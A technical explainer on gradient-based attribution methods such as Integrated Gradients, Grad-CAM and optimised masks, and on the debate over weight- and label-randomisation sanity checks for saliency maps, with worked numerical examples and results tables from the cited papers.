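|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Loss on training examples | Weights | The current weights, and again after every update | The weights | A trained network |
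| Adversarial example | Score or loss for a class | Input | The original input, then each altered copy | The input, within a small limit | An input that the network misclassifies |
| Activation maximisation | A logit or a hidden unit's activation | Input | A starting image, then each altered version | The whole image | A synthetic image that excites the class or unit |
| Integrated Gradients | Score | Input | Points on the line from baseline to input | Nothing | One number per feature |
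| Grad-CAM | Score | Activations of a convolutional layer | The input alone | Nothing | A coarse heatmap |

Training, adversarial examples and activation maximisation are forms of optimisation. Each computes a gradient, takes a small step that should improve some objective, and usually repeats the process from there. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers. Adversarial examples and activation maximisation keep the weights fixed and change the input to raise or lower a score. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM change neither the weights nor the input. Integrated Gradients does run the network on altered copies of a photograph, but only to measure the gradient at each copy.

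*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes adversarial examples as the result of an optimisation that finds an imperceptible pattern of noise which, when added to an image, makes the network misclassify it. Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If the derivative of a logit with respect to each number has size 0.001, changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit will raise it by about 1.5, provided the derivatives stay roughly constant.

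Selvaraju and colleagues point out that images synthesised by activation maximisation describe a model overall, not its prediction for a specific image. An image optimised for "dog" may show what increases the dog logit, but not why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog".

### One model, three uses of its derivatives

The two-feature function used earlier to illustrate Integrated Gradients becomes a small trainable model if its terms have weights:

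F = a·x₁x₂ + b·x₁

With a = b = 1 and the input (2, 3), F is 8. Its derivatives are 4 and 2 with respect to the inputs, and 6 and 2 with respect to the weights a and b.

| Use | Calculation | Result | F afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2 × 2.5 and 3 × 1 | Attributions of 5 and 3 | 8 |
| Ascent step of 0.1 on the input | 2 + 0.1 × 4 and 3 + 0.1 × 2 | Input (2.4, 3.2) | 10.08 |
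| Descent step of 0.01 on the loss ½(F − 10)² | 1 + 0.01 × 12 and 1 + 0.01 × 4 | a = 1.12, b = 1.04 | 8.80 |

For the training step, we assume that the correct answer for this input is 10. The derivative of the loss with respect to F is then 8 − 10 = −2. Multiplying this by 6 and 2 gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, −12 and −4. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of these derivatives from the weights, so both weights increase, and the loss falls from 2 to 0.72.

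The ascent step raises F by changing the input, while the training step raises it by changing the model. Because the model has changed after the training step, Integrated Gradients now gives different attributions for the same input, 5.44 and 3.36, which sum to 8.80.

### Which change would help, and who gets the credit

As in the investment example, a derivative shows which small change would raise the score, while an attribution divides up an existing difference, here the difference of 8 between the scores of the input and the baseline.

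A feature's attribution and its gradient at the input can have opposite signs. Suppose F = 4x − x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3. The score rises from 0 to 4 at x = 2 and then falls to 3. Since x is the only feature, it receives the whole change in score, so its attribution is 3. But the derivative at the input is −2, so lowering x to 2.8 would raise the score to 3.36. A loan applicant who wants a better score needs to know the derivative or try some changes. The attribution of 3 would mislead them if they took it as advice to increase x.

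Even the original description of Grad-CAM mixes these questions. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that they want the pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the class score, but a Grad-CAM map doesn't identify those pixels. In the pooling-head example, the gradient is 0.5 at all four positions of the first feature map, so raising the activation at any of them by 1 would raise the score by 0.5. Yet this feature map adds heat only at the two positions where its activation is above zero. The heat therefore depends on the activations the image produces as well as on the gradients. The gradients are also taken with respect to activations rather than pixels, and brightening a pixel can lower the activations that depend on it.

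### The straight path does not follow the gradient

Integrated Gradients fixes its path before it computes any derivatives. The path is the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the network affects only the slopes at the points along it.

In the example with a = b = 1, every step along the line points in the direction (2, 3). The gradient is (1, 0) at the baseline, (2.5, 1) halfway along and (4, 2) at the input, so the line never points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient ascent moves wherever the score rises fastest, so from the baseline it would begin by raising x₁ alone. With very small steps, it would follow the curve x₂ = √(1 + x₁²) − 1, which passes through (2, 1.24) and never reaches the input at (2, 3), where a path method has to end.

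### Paths chosen by gradients

Some variants do use gradients to choose the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* avoids large gradients to reduce noise, which does not cancel along the straight line because the gradients at different points tend to be similar. At each step, it finds the pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives (the lowest 10% of those that have not yet reached their final intensity) and moves only those towards their values in the input. This is almost the reverse of gradient ascent, since the pixels with the largest derivatives move last.

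The two-feature example shows how this can affect the attributions. At (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so x₂ moves first. It rises to 3 without changing the score, because x₂ has no effect while x₁ is 0. Then x₁ rises from 0 to 2 with a slope of 4. The attributions are therefore 8 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, although setting x₂ to zero would lower the score from 8 to 2. Myana and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that avoiding high gradients discards useful information along with the noise.

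A second version of the method limits this effect by making the path return to the straight line at evenly spaced points, called anchors. In the example, one anchor gives attributions of 6.5 and 1.5, and 20 anchors give 5.14 and 2.86, close to the 5 and 3 of the straight path.

The anchors also matter on real images. *Guided Integrated Gradients* measures how well maps agree with human annotations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

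| Images | Edge detector | Straight path | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (Inception network) | 0.610 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Retina photographs | 0.643 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

On the retina photographs, the guided method without anchors did worse than an edge detector, which does not use the network at all.

The paper also tests both methods on closed loops, which start at an image, pass through random points and return to the same image. Reversing a loop reverses its attributions, so the average over all loops is zero for every feature, and the paper treats any nonzero result as an error. On the Inception network, the guided method's mean squared error was about a quarter of the straight path's. But a nonzero result for one loop can come from interaction between features rather than noise. For the smooth function x₁x₂, whose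 two features interact, straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 0), on to (1, 1) and back to (0, 0) give attributions of −½ and ½.

Myana and colleagues found less benefit from the guided path when they compared it with the straight path on six image classifiers. They do not mention anchors. The guided path did worse on all six classifiers in two tests, one that deletes pixels in order of attribution and one that restores them to a blurred image and measures accuracy. In a third test, which reveals pixels and measures the network's confidence, it did better on two of the six.

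Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, let gradients choose the baseline as well as the path:

1. Pick a reference image from another class.
2. Change the input by gradient descent so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer move closer to those of the reference image.
3. Use the final image as the baseline and the sequence of intermediate images as the path.
4. Integrate the gradient of the score along this path.

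Each step's contribution in IG2 is therefore a product of two gradients, one of the score and one of the distance to the reference. These can differ in sign, so a feature can get a negative attribution. If the path followed the gradient of the score instead, every contribution would be a squared derivative, and no attribution could be negative.

Zhuo and Ge illustrate the method with the score max(x₁, x₂ − 1), the input (3, 3) and the reference (0, 0). On the straight line between these points, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so x₁ gets credit for the whole change of 3. Gradient descent from the input first lowers x₁ until the two terms are equal, then lowers both features and ends at the baseline (0, 1), so x₂ gets some of the credit. Zhuo and Ge find this more intuitive. If x₁ were zero, x₂ would keep the score at 2, which supports their view, but setting x₂ to zero would leave the score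 at 3, which supports giving x₂ no credit.

Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that their search for a baseline is the same procedure as an adversarial attack, except that an attack keeps the altered image within a small distance of the original. They argue that their baselines still look realistic, but the quantity they minimise includes no term for realism. Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected an adversarially altered image as a baseline because the attributions could include artefacts of the alteration.

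On ImageNet, IG2 located objects much better than straight paths did, but straight paths from training images did about as well in a deletion test. For agreement with the annotated object, IG2 scored 0.805, compared with 0.666 for straight paths from training images and 0.536 for a straight path from a black image. In the deletion test, where lower is better, IG2 scored 0.115, compared with 0.116 for paths from training images and 0.205 for the path from a black image.

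### Masks found by optimisation

Fong and Vedaldi use optimisation to produce the explanation itself. They look for the smallest part of an image whose deletion makes the score collapse. A mask assigns each pixel u a number mᵤ between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), and deleting a pixel means replacing it with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to minimise

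λ × Σᵤ (1 − mᵤ) + F(masked image)

The first term adds a penalty of λ for every deleted pixel, and the second is the class's softmax probability. The weights stay fixed, but the network processes a new altered image at each of about 300 steps.

If deleting a pixel means setting it to zero, the derivatives of the score with respect to the mask, evaluated at all ones, are the products of gradient and input. In the two-feature example, the masked score is 6m₁m₂ + 2m₁, and its derivatives at m₁ = m₂ = 1 are 8 and 6. Optimising the mask to completion instead selects which features to delete. With λ = 1, the objective to be minimised is 8 if the mask keeps both features, 1 if it deletes only x₁, 3 if it deletes only x₂ and 2 if it deletes both. The best mask deletes only x₁, because x₂ has no effect once x₁ is gone.

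Fong and Vedaldi also define the opposite task, finding the smallest part of the image that preserves the score. In the example, preserving the score requires both features, since x₁ alone gives only 2. The deletion mask shows a small change that destroys the prediction and the preservation mask shows what is enough to keep it, but neither divides the score of 8 between the features.

Searching for a destructive change also risks finding an adversarial example. In one photograph, the unrestricted optimisation added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it drew sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting the pole the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring cells and shift the image slightly at random during the search. These restrictions make the mask less likely to rely on quirks of the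 network, but also cause it to miss very small objects.

To check that the masks did not depend on such quirks, they blurred the masks, turned them into simple on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. The score still fell quickly whether they replaced the deleted regions with a constant colour, noise or blur. This is better evidence than the fall in score during the optimisation, which the procedure was designed to produce.

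Because the masks correspond to actual edits, users can test them. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training images for this class contained more spoons than jars.

They also optimised masks for adversarial images, and a classifier could tell these masks from those for normal images with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the masks to the adversarial images restored the network's original top prediction in about 41% of cases, since optimising a mask to delete whatever supports the false label can also delete the added noise.

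### Training that penalises attributions

Attributions can also become part of the training objective. Chen and colleagues do this to make a network's maps less sensitive to small changes in the input. For each training image x, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss(x) + λ × max Σᵢ |IGᵢ|

Here IGᵢ is the attribution of pixel i for the change in the loss between x and a slightly altered copy. The maximum is over all copies within a small distance of x. Each training step first adjusts the copy by gradient ascent to increase the penalty, with the weights fixed, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the objective, with the copy fixed. Integrated Gradients still only measures a difference, but training now uses that measurement to change the network.

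Completeness connects this to adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to raise its loss. Without the absolute values, the attributions would sum to the loss at the copy minus the loss at x. With λ = 1, the objective would then be the largest loss at any nearby copy, which adversarial training minimises. The absolute values make the penalty stricter, because attributions of 3 and −3 would cancel in a plain sum but add 6 to the penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that the two objectives coincide for single-layer networks with the usual losses.

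They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and a combination of adversarial training with their penalty. The last column shows how many of the most important pixels (100 for digits and 1,000 for flowers) stayed the same after an attack on the map:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Overlap of top pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 99.17% | 0.00% | 46.61% |
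| | Adversarial | 98.40% | 92.47% | 62.56% |
| | With attribution penalty | 98.34% | 88.17% | 72.45% |
| Flowers | Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% |
| | Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% |
| | With attribution penalty | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% |

Adversarial training alone accounts for most of the improvement on both datasets, and the penalty adds about ten percentage points. The optimisation was also far from complete. With the penalty alone, the loss on the digits was about 1 when training stopped, but the attribution term was between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives the method requires may be numerically unstable, or that the architecture may be unsuitable.

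The stable maps describe the retrained network, so they don't correct the original network's maps. Chen and colleagues also note that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct.

### Gradients of the weights depend on how the network is written

Engineers also use gradients with respect to the weights to judge which parts of a network are important, for example when deciding which parts to remove to shrink it. Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that these judgements can change even when the network still computes the same function.

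In the two-feature model, suppose that the weight a is a product of two weights, u × v. Setting u = v = 1 gives the same function as setting u = 10 and v = 0.1:

| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| F at (2, 3) | 8 | 8 |
| Derivative with respect to u | 6 | 0.6 |
| Derivative with respect to v | 6 | 60 |
| Derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
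| F after the training step from above | 9.61 | 80.17 |

The weight v looks ten times as important in the second version, and the same training step far overshoots the target of 10. The input gradients and Integrated Gradients do not change, since both satisfy implementation invariance.

Transformers contain many such products. Each attention head has a query matrix and a key matrix, and only their product affects how much weight the head gives to each token. Kim multiplied one matrix by a constant and divided the other by it, using different constants for different heads, and checked that the predictions stayed the same. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was only one in three.

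In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, Kim removed the 22 heads with the lowest gradients from two equivalent versions of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The two lists of heads differed in four places. One pruned network was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, which is close to chance. Kim also proves that suitable rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as their gradients are not zero.

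The extreme case comes from deliberate rescaling, and the public models that Kim examined were only slightly unbalanced. But some compression tools routinely rescale weights this way, and in one test mild rescaling changed accuracy after pruning by almost 18 percentage points. Equalising the sizes of the paired matrices before ranking the heads made the choices identical in every pruning test, although removing the chosen heads could still damage the network.

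Optimising an input has a similar weakness, because the result depends on the units of the features. If x₂ is measured in units ten times as large, its value is 0.3 and its derivative is 20. An ascent step of 0.1 then moves it to 2.3, which is 23 in the old units instead of 3.2. Integrated Gradients still gives attributions of 5 and 3.

Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to activations, which Kim notes can also change when the network is rewritten. Simple rescaling does not affect the heatmap, because if a feature map becomes ten times as large and the weights applied to it become a tenth as large, the product of activation and gradient stays the same. Other changes do affect it, such as the padding in the previous section, which left the heatmap blank without changing the score.

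## Do the maps change when the model's learned weights are destroyed?

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers makes the predictions useless, so a map that explained the old predictions should change too. If the map stays the same, it can't have shown what the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two randomisation tests and applied them to Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and several other methods.

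### The two tests

The first test randomises the weights of a trained network. In the cascading version, the researchers randomise the layer that produces the logits, then work down towards the input one layer at a time, computing a new map after each step. In the independent version, they randomise a single layer and leave the rest as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

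They used Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a network of dense layers, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution led to the same findings.

The second test randomises the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks on them until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks can only memorise their training images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. In their medical example, if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned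 diagnoses, the map does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

### Four measures of similarity

To decide whether a map has changed, they used four measures:

- **Signed rank correlation** (Spearman's) sorts the pixels of each map by attribution and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.
- **Unsigned rank correlation** does the same after taking absolute values, so attributions of −5 and 5 rank equally.
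- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares the averages and patterns of two maps within small windows, here 5 by 5 pixels.
- **HOG similarity** compares the directions of the edges in different parts of the two maps.

They used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, since both suit natural images. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero, so values well above zero indicate some real resemblance.

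### Results by method

| Method | After randomising the weights | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changes | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Outline of the object stays visible, but signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Mixed |

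Adebayo and colleagues used Guided Backpropagation to map a bone X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's ages, then did the same for that architecture with random weights. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor cannot use either to learn which bones the trained network relies on. Guided Grad-CAM also fails this test, which is unsurprising because it takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation.

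For Integrated Gradients, the answer depends on the measure. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception-v3. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity also indicated that the map resembled the original. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

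The label test gave similar results. The input gradient changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat, but most of the digit still had positive values. Many Integrated Gradients attributions changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had memorised random labels.

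### Why Integrated Gradients keeps the outline

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's value, and that value doesn't depend on the weights. Black pixels therefore get zero attribution in any network, and bright pixels tend to get large positive or negative attributions.

Four pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose their values are 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, and the trained network's average slopes at the last two are 2 and 1. The attributions are then 0, 0, 0.4 and 1. In a randomised network, let these two slopes have sizes 3 and 2 but random signs:

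| Random slopes | Attributions | Unsigned rank correlation with the trained map | Signed rank correlation with the trained map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0, 0, 0.6, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 and 2 | 0, 0, −0.6, 2 | 1 | ⅓ |
| 3 and −2 | 0, 0, 0.6, −2 | 1 | −⅓ |
| −3 and −2 | 0, 0, −0.6, −2 | 1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | 1 | 0 |

The unsigned correlation is perfect in every row because pixel brightness determines the order. The signed correlation averages zero because the signs come from the random network.

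Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with a linear model, whose input gradient is its list of weights w. With random weights, the gradient map is white noise, while Integrated Gradients produces a noisy copy of the image. Their derivation gives the attributions as (x − x′) × w/2 because it mistakenly treats the slope at position α on the path as wα. The slope is w everywhere, so the factor of ½ should not be there, and including it makes the attributions add up to only half the change in score. The error does not affect the argument, since halving every attribution changes neither the pattern nor the ranking.

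Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from this multiplication. They randomised an Inception network and computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor x − x′. Removing the factor almost halved SSIM and made the maps look random from the third randomised layer onwards. They advise users to compare both versions, although the version without the factor does not satisfy completeness.

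The problem is much smaller for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentences as positive or negative. Even with the factor, the typical similarity between the original and randomised attributions was close to zero. An embedding has no visible outline to preserve. A word's attribution is also the sum of the attributions for all the numbers in its embedding, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel in that sum.

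### Signs, black pixels and the reply from Google

The dispute over signs began with an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, attribute its result for their method on MNIST to ignoring the signs of attributions and including pixels whose attribution must be zero.

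Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so two unsigned maps agree on most of their pixels whatever the model's weights are. Sundararajan and Taly show that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their positions are set to zero, and about 0.98 if the same 80% are.

They therefore recalculated the correlations, averaged over 50 images:

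| Version of the rank correlation | Result as the network is randomised |
|---|---|
| Unsigned, all pixels | Stays close to 1 |
| Unsigned, non-black pixels only | Drops sharply, then levels off at about 0.4 |
| Signed, all pixels | Falls to 0 |

The 0.4 in the middle row also comes from multiplying by the input. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the pixel values by random numbers instead of slopes, two maps made this way had an average correlation of 0.424. The randomised network's maps therefore resemble the trained network's about as much as this multiplication alone would make them.

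They also displayed positive and negative attributions separately. For a handwritten 8, parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative as the weights became random. Whole strokes stood out in the trained network's maps, while the random networks' maps showed disjointed fragments. The sum of the attributions also approached zero, as completeness requires when the logit falls to near zero, but this change isn't visible when each map is scaled to its own minimum and maximum.

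Adebayo and colleagues included signed correlations in their later paper, so the two groups largely agree on the numbers but disagree on what counts as the explanation. The signed numbers depend on the weights, but a single-colour picture of their absolute values mostly shows the input image. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that people usually look at pictures rather than numbers, and that visualisation needs more work. They also say they have not shown that the method is trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

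Lucatelli and colleagues help separate these effects by comparing the trained weather model's maps with those of models with random weights, and both kinds of map with the input itself. They use five sets of random weights and report the one whose map most resembles the trained model's, which makes the test harder to pass. Integrated Gradients gave stable results for 50 random predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors, and gradient times input also did well.

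### How an untrained network finds edges

Even the plain gradient can trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that slides one filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

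A single row of pixels shows this. Let the filter multiply each pixel by 2 and subtract its right-hand neighbour, and let the row continue with the same values on both sides:

| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response before ReLU | 1 | 1 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each pixel's gradient is the sum of 2 from its own response and −1 from the response to its left, counting only active responses. The gradient is therefore 1 everywhere except at the step from 1 to 5. Nobody trained this filter, and many other filters whose response changes sign at the step would also mark it. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to networks with many layers.

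For trained networks, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants looked the most like the output of an edge detector. These maps also changed the least when the weights were randomised. The researchers then reduced an image to its edges and recomputed the maps. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those of the full image, which suggests that these methods mostly display edges.

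### Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it looks

Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but it would fail if judged only by their SSIM results for Inception-v3. Grad-CAM is at the top of that graph with Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that fail.

A likely reason lies in how SSIM works. For two maps A and B, it computes the following value in each window:

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

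Here μ_A and μ_B are the averages, σ_A² and σ_B² the variances, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. A Grad-CAM map is enlarged from a coarse grid, so it barely varies within a 5 by 5 pixel window. The variances and covariance are therefore close to zero, which makes the second factor close to C₂/C₂ = 1 whatever the maps look like. A high SSIM is thus weak evidence that two Grad-CAM maps are alike.

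There is also a reason to expect some genuine similarity. Grad-CAM combines feature maps, and randomising the layers above them does not change the feature maps themselves. The pooling-head example from the section on Grad-CAM had the feature maps [1, 0; 0, 2] and [0, 3; 1, 0], with weights 2 and −1. If someone replaces these with random weights, the result depends on their signs:

| Signs of the random weights | Scaled Grad-CAM map |
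|---|---|
| + and − | [0.5, 0; 0, 1], the same as before |
| − and + | [0, 1; 0.33, 0] |
| + and + | Heat at all four positions |
| − and − | Blank |

If each sign is equally likely, the map stays the same a quarter of the time. A real network has hundreds of feature maps, so an exact repeat is unlikely. But a position where every feature map is zero stays at zero in the Grad-CAM map, whatever the weights in later layers. The maps are right to agree there, because such a position contributes nothing to the score before or after randomisation.

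### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail this test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one both respond to the digit. Their maps can therefore be similar even if the method describes each network correctly. ImageNet photographs often have one centred object, which may create the same problem.

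They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use to test it. Their remedy is to build tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what an untrained one responds to:

| Images | What the network has to predict | What the trained network's maps highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | Whether the digit is complete | A visibly different pattern from the random network's |
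| Digits, some with a rectangle or circle added | In one version the added shape, in another the digit | The shape or the digit, depending on the version |
| Pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon | The class of the photograph that belongs to a chosen group of five classes | Only the relevant photograph |

They tested the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and both passed. In the photograph task, an untrained network's maps covered both pictures, while the trained network's maps concentrated on the one that determined the label. Guided Backpropagation is therefore not always independent of the weights. Their evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, and they did not test Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM.

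Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they object that a carefully designed test may be so easy that it cannot tell good methods from bad ones. However, their result does not help someone with an ordinary photograph of a single object. If Guided Backpropagation produces the same map of that photograph for a trained and a random network, the map cannot show what the trained network learned.

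The architecture matters as well. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored the changes in 15 detections by eye on six criteria, such as whether the texture of the map changed and whether the map acted as an edge detector:

| Network | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
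|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Higher scores mean the map is more sensitive to the weights. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the network than on the explanation method. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation's high score there is a score for the plain gradient. For Faster R-CNN, the random network's Guided Backpropagation maps showed a checkerboard pattern that looked similar from map to map, so SSIM was high even though the pattern's centre moved.

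### Why noise does well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against ranking methods by how much their maps change after randomisation, because low similarity can simply mean that the maps are noisy.

The SSIM formula shows why. Suppose that in some window both maps have the same average and a variance of 1, and that C₂ is 0.01. If the maps are identical, their covariance is 1 and SSIM is 2.01/2.01 = 1. If they are unrelated noise, their covariance is 0 and SSIM is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps.

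A method that ignored the network and drew a random number for each pixel would therefore score almost perfectly while explaining nothing. This matters in practice because the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so rapidly from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. Binder and colleagues argue that this noise helps the input gradient and gradient times input score well, and helps Integrated Gradients to a lesser degree.

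Computing the map twice for the same trained network and image would detect pure noise, because random numbers would differ between the two runs. It would not detect noise in the gradients, which is the same every time for a given network and image.

### What randomisation leaves intact

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some similarity to the original, because randomising the top of a network doesn't destroy everything below it. They give three reasons.

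If a network's lower layers do not respond to part of an image, the layers above cannot use that part, whether their weights are trained or random. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG-16 and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The outline of a fish and the contours of fingers still stood out in the maps, while a lake's surface and an area of grass still scored low.

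Large activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the large activations together raise the unit's input, the small ones have at most about a 3% chance of raising it by at least as much. Randomising the weights changes the signs of the contributions, but the largest contributions still come from regions with large activations. Binder and colleagues therefore agree with Sundararajan and Taly that comparisons ignoring sign are especially misleading.

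Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the output of a later layer. If a logit of 6 consists of 5 from the skip connection and 1 from the randomised layer, a faithful map still has to account for the same 5. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections. Its logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation barely changed. Because the network still worked in much the same way, a completely different map would have been inaccurate.

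These arguments are strongest when the layers below the random ones are still trained. They are a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose map of the bone X-ray looked the same even when every weight was random.

### The clash with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues began their study because two kinds of test ranked the same methods differently. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three trained networks. In the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest average attributions, one after another, and measured how far the probability of the class fell.

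| Methods | Change under weight randomisation | Occlusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Larger | Worse |
| Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation | Smaller | Better |

Guided Backpropagation fails Adebayo and colleagues' test, yet the regions it highlights matter more to the trained network than those highlighted by Integrated Gradients. Both results can be true because the objects in ImageNet photographs have many edges. A method that mostly marks edges will therefore often highlight regions the network needs, even if it would highlight the same regions for an untrained network.

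Binder and colleagues prefer the occlusion test because it examines the trained network that people use, whereas a randomised network has no practical purpose. But they concede that the occlusion test's altered images can be implausible, and that altering them differently would give different results. The comparison doesn't include Grad-CAM.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

If a map hardly changes when all the weights are randomised, it cannot show what the network learned from training, such as whether it relies on snow to recognise wolves. This conclusion applies only to the network and images tested, because the same method can respond to the weights on another task, as Yona and Greenfeld found. If researchers randomised only some of the layers, they need to know how much the predictions changed before they can call a largely unchanged map a failure.

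Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, assuming that noise did not produce the change. For example, a method could compute Integrated Gradients and then mirror the map from left to right. Mirroring moves the pixels of the trained and random maps in the same way, so the rank correlation between them stays the same. The mirrored method therefore passes whenever the original does, even though it highlights the wrong side of the image. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

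Binder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but want to use the test only to decide whether a method passes. Among methods that pass, lower similarity between the maps before and after the change does not mean a better explanation. Even to interpret a pass or fail for Integrated Gradients, we need to know whether the comparison counted the signs of the attributions.

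### Repairs and recent practice

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions of the weight test, which it calls the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomises all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing the two maps directly.

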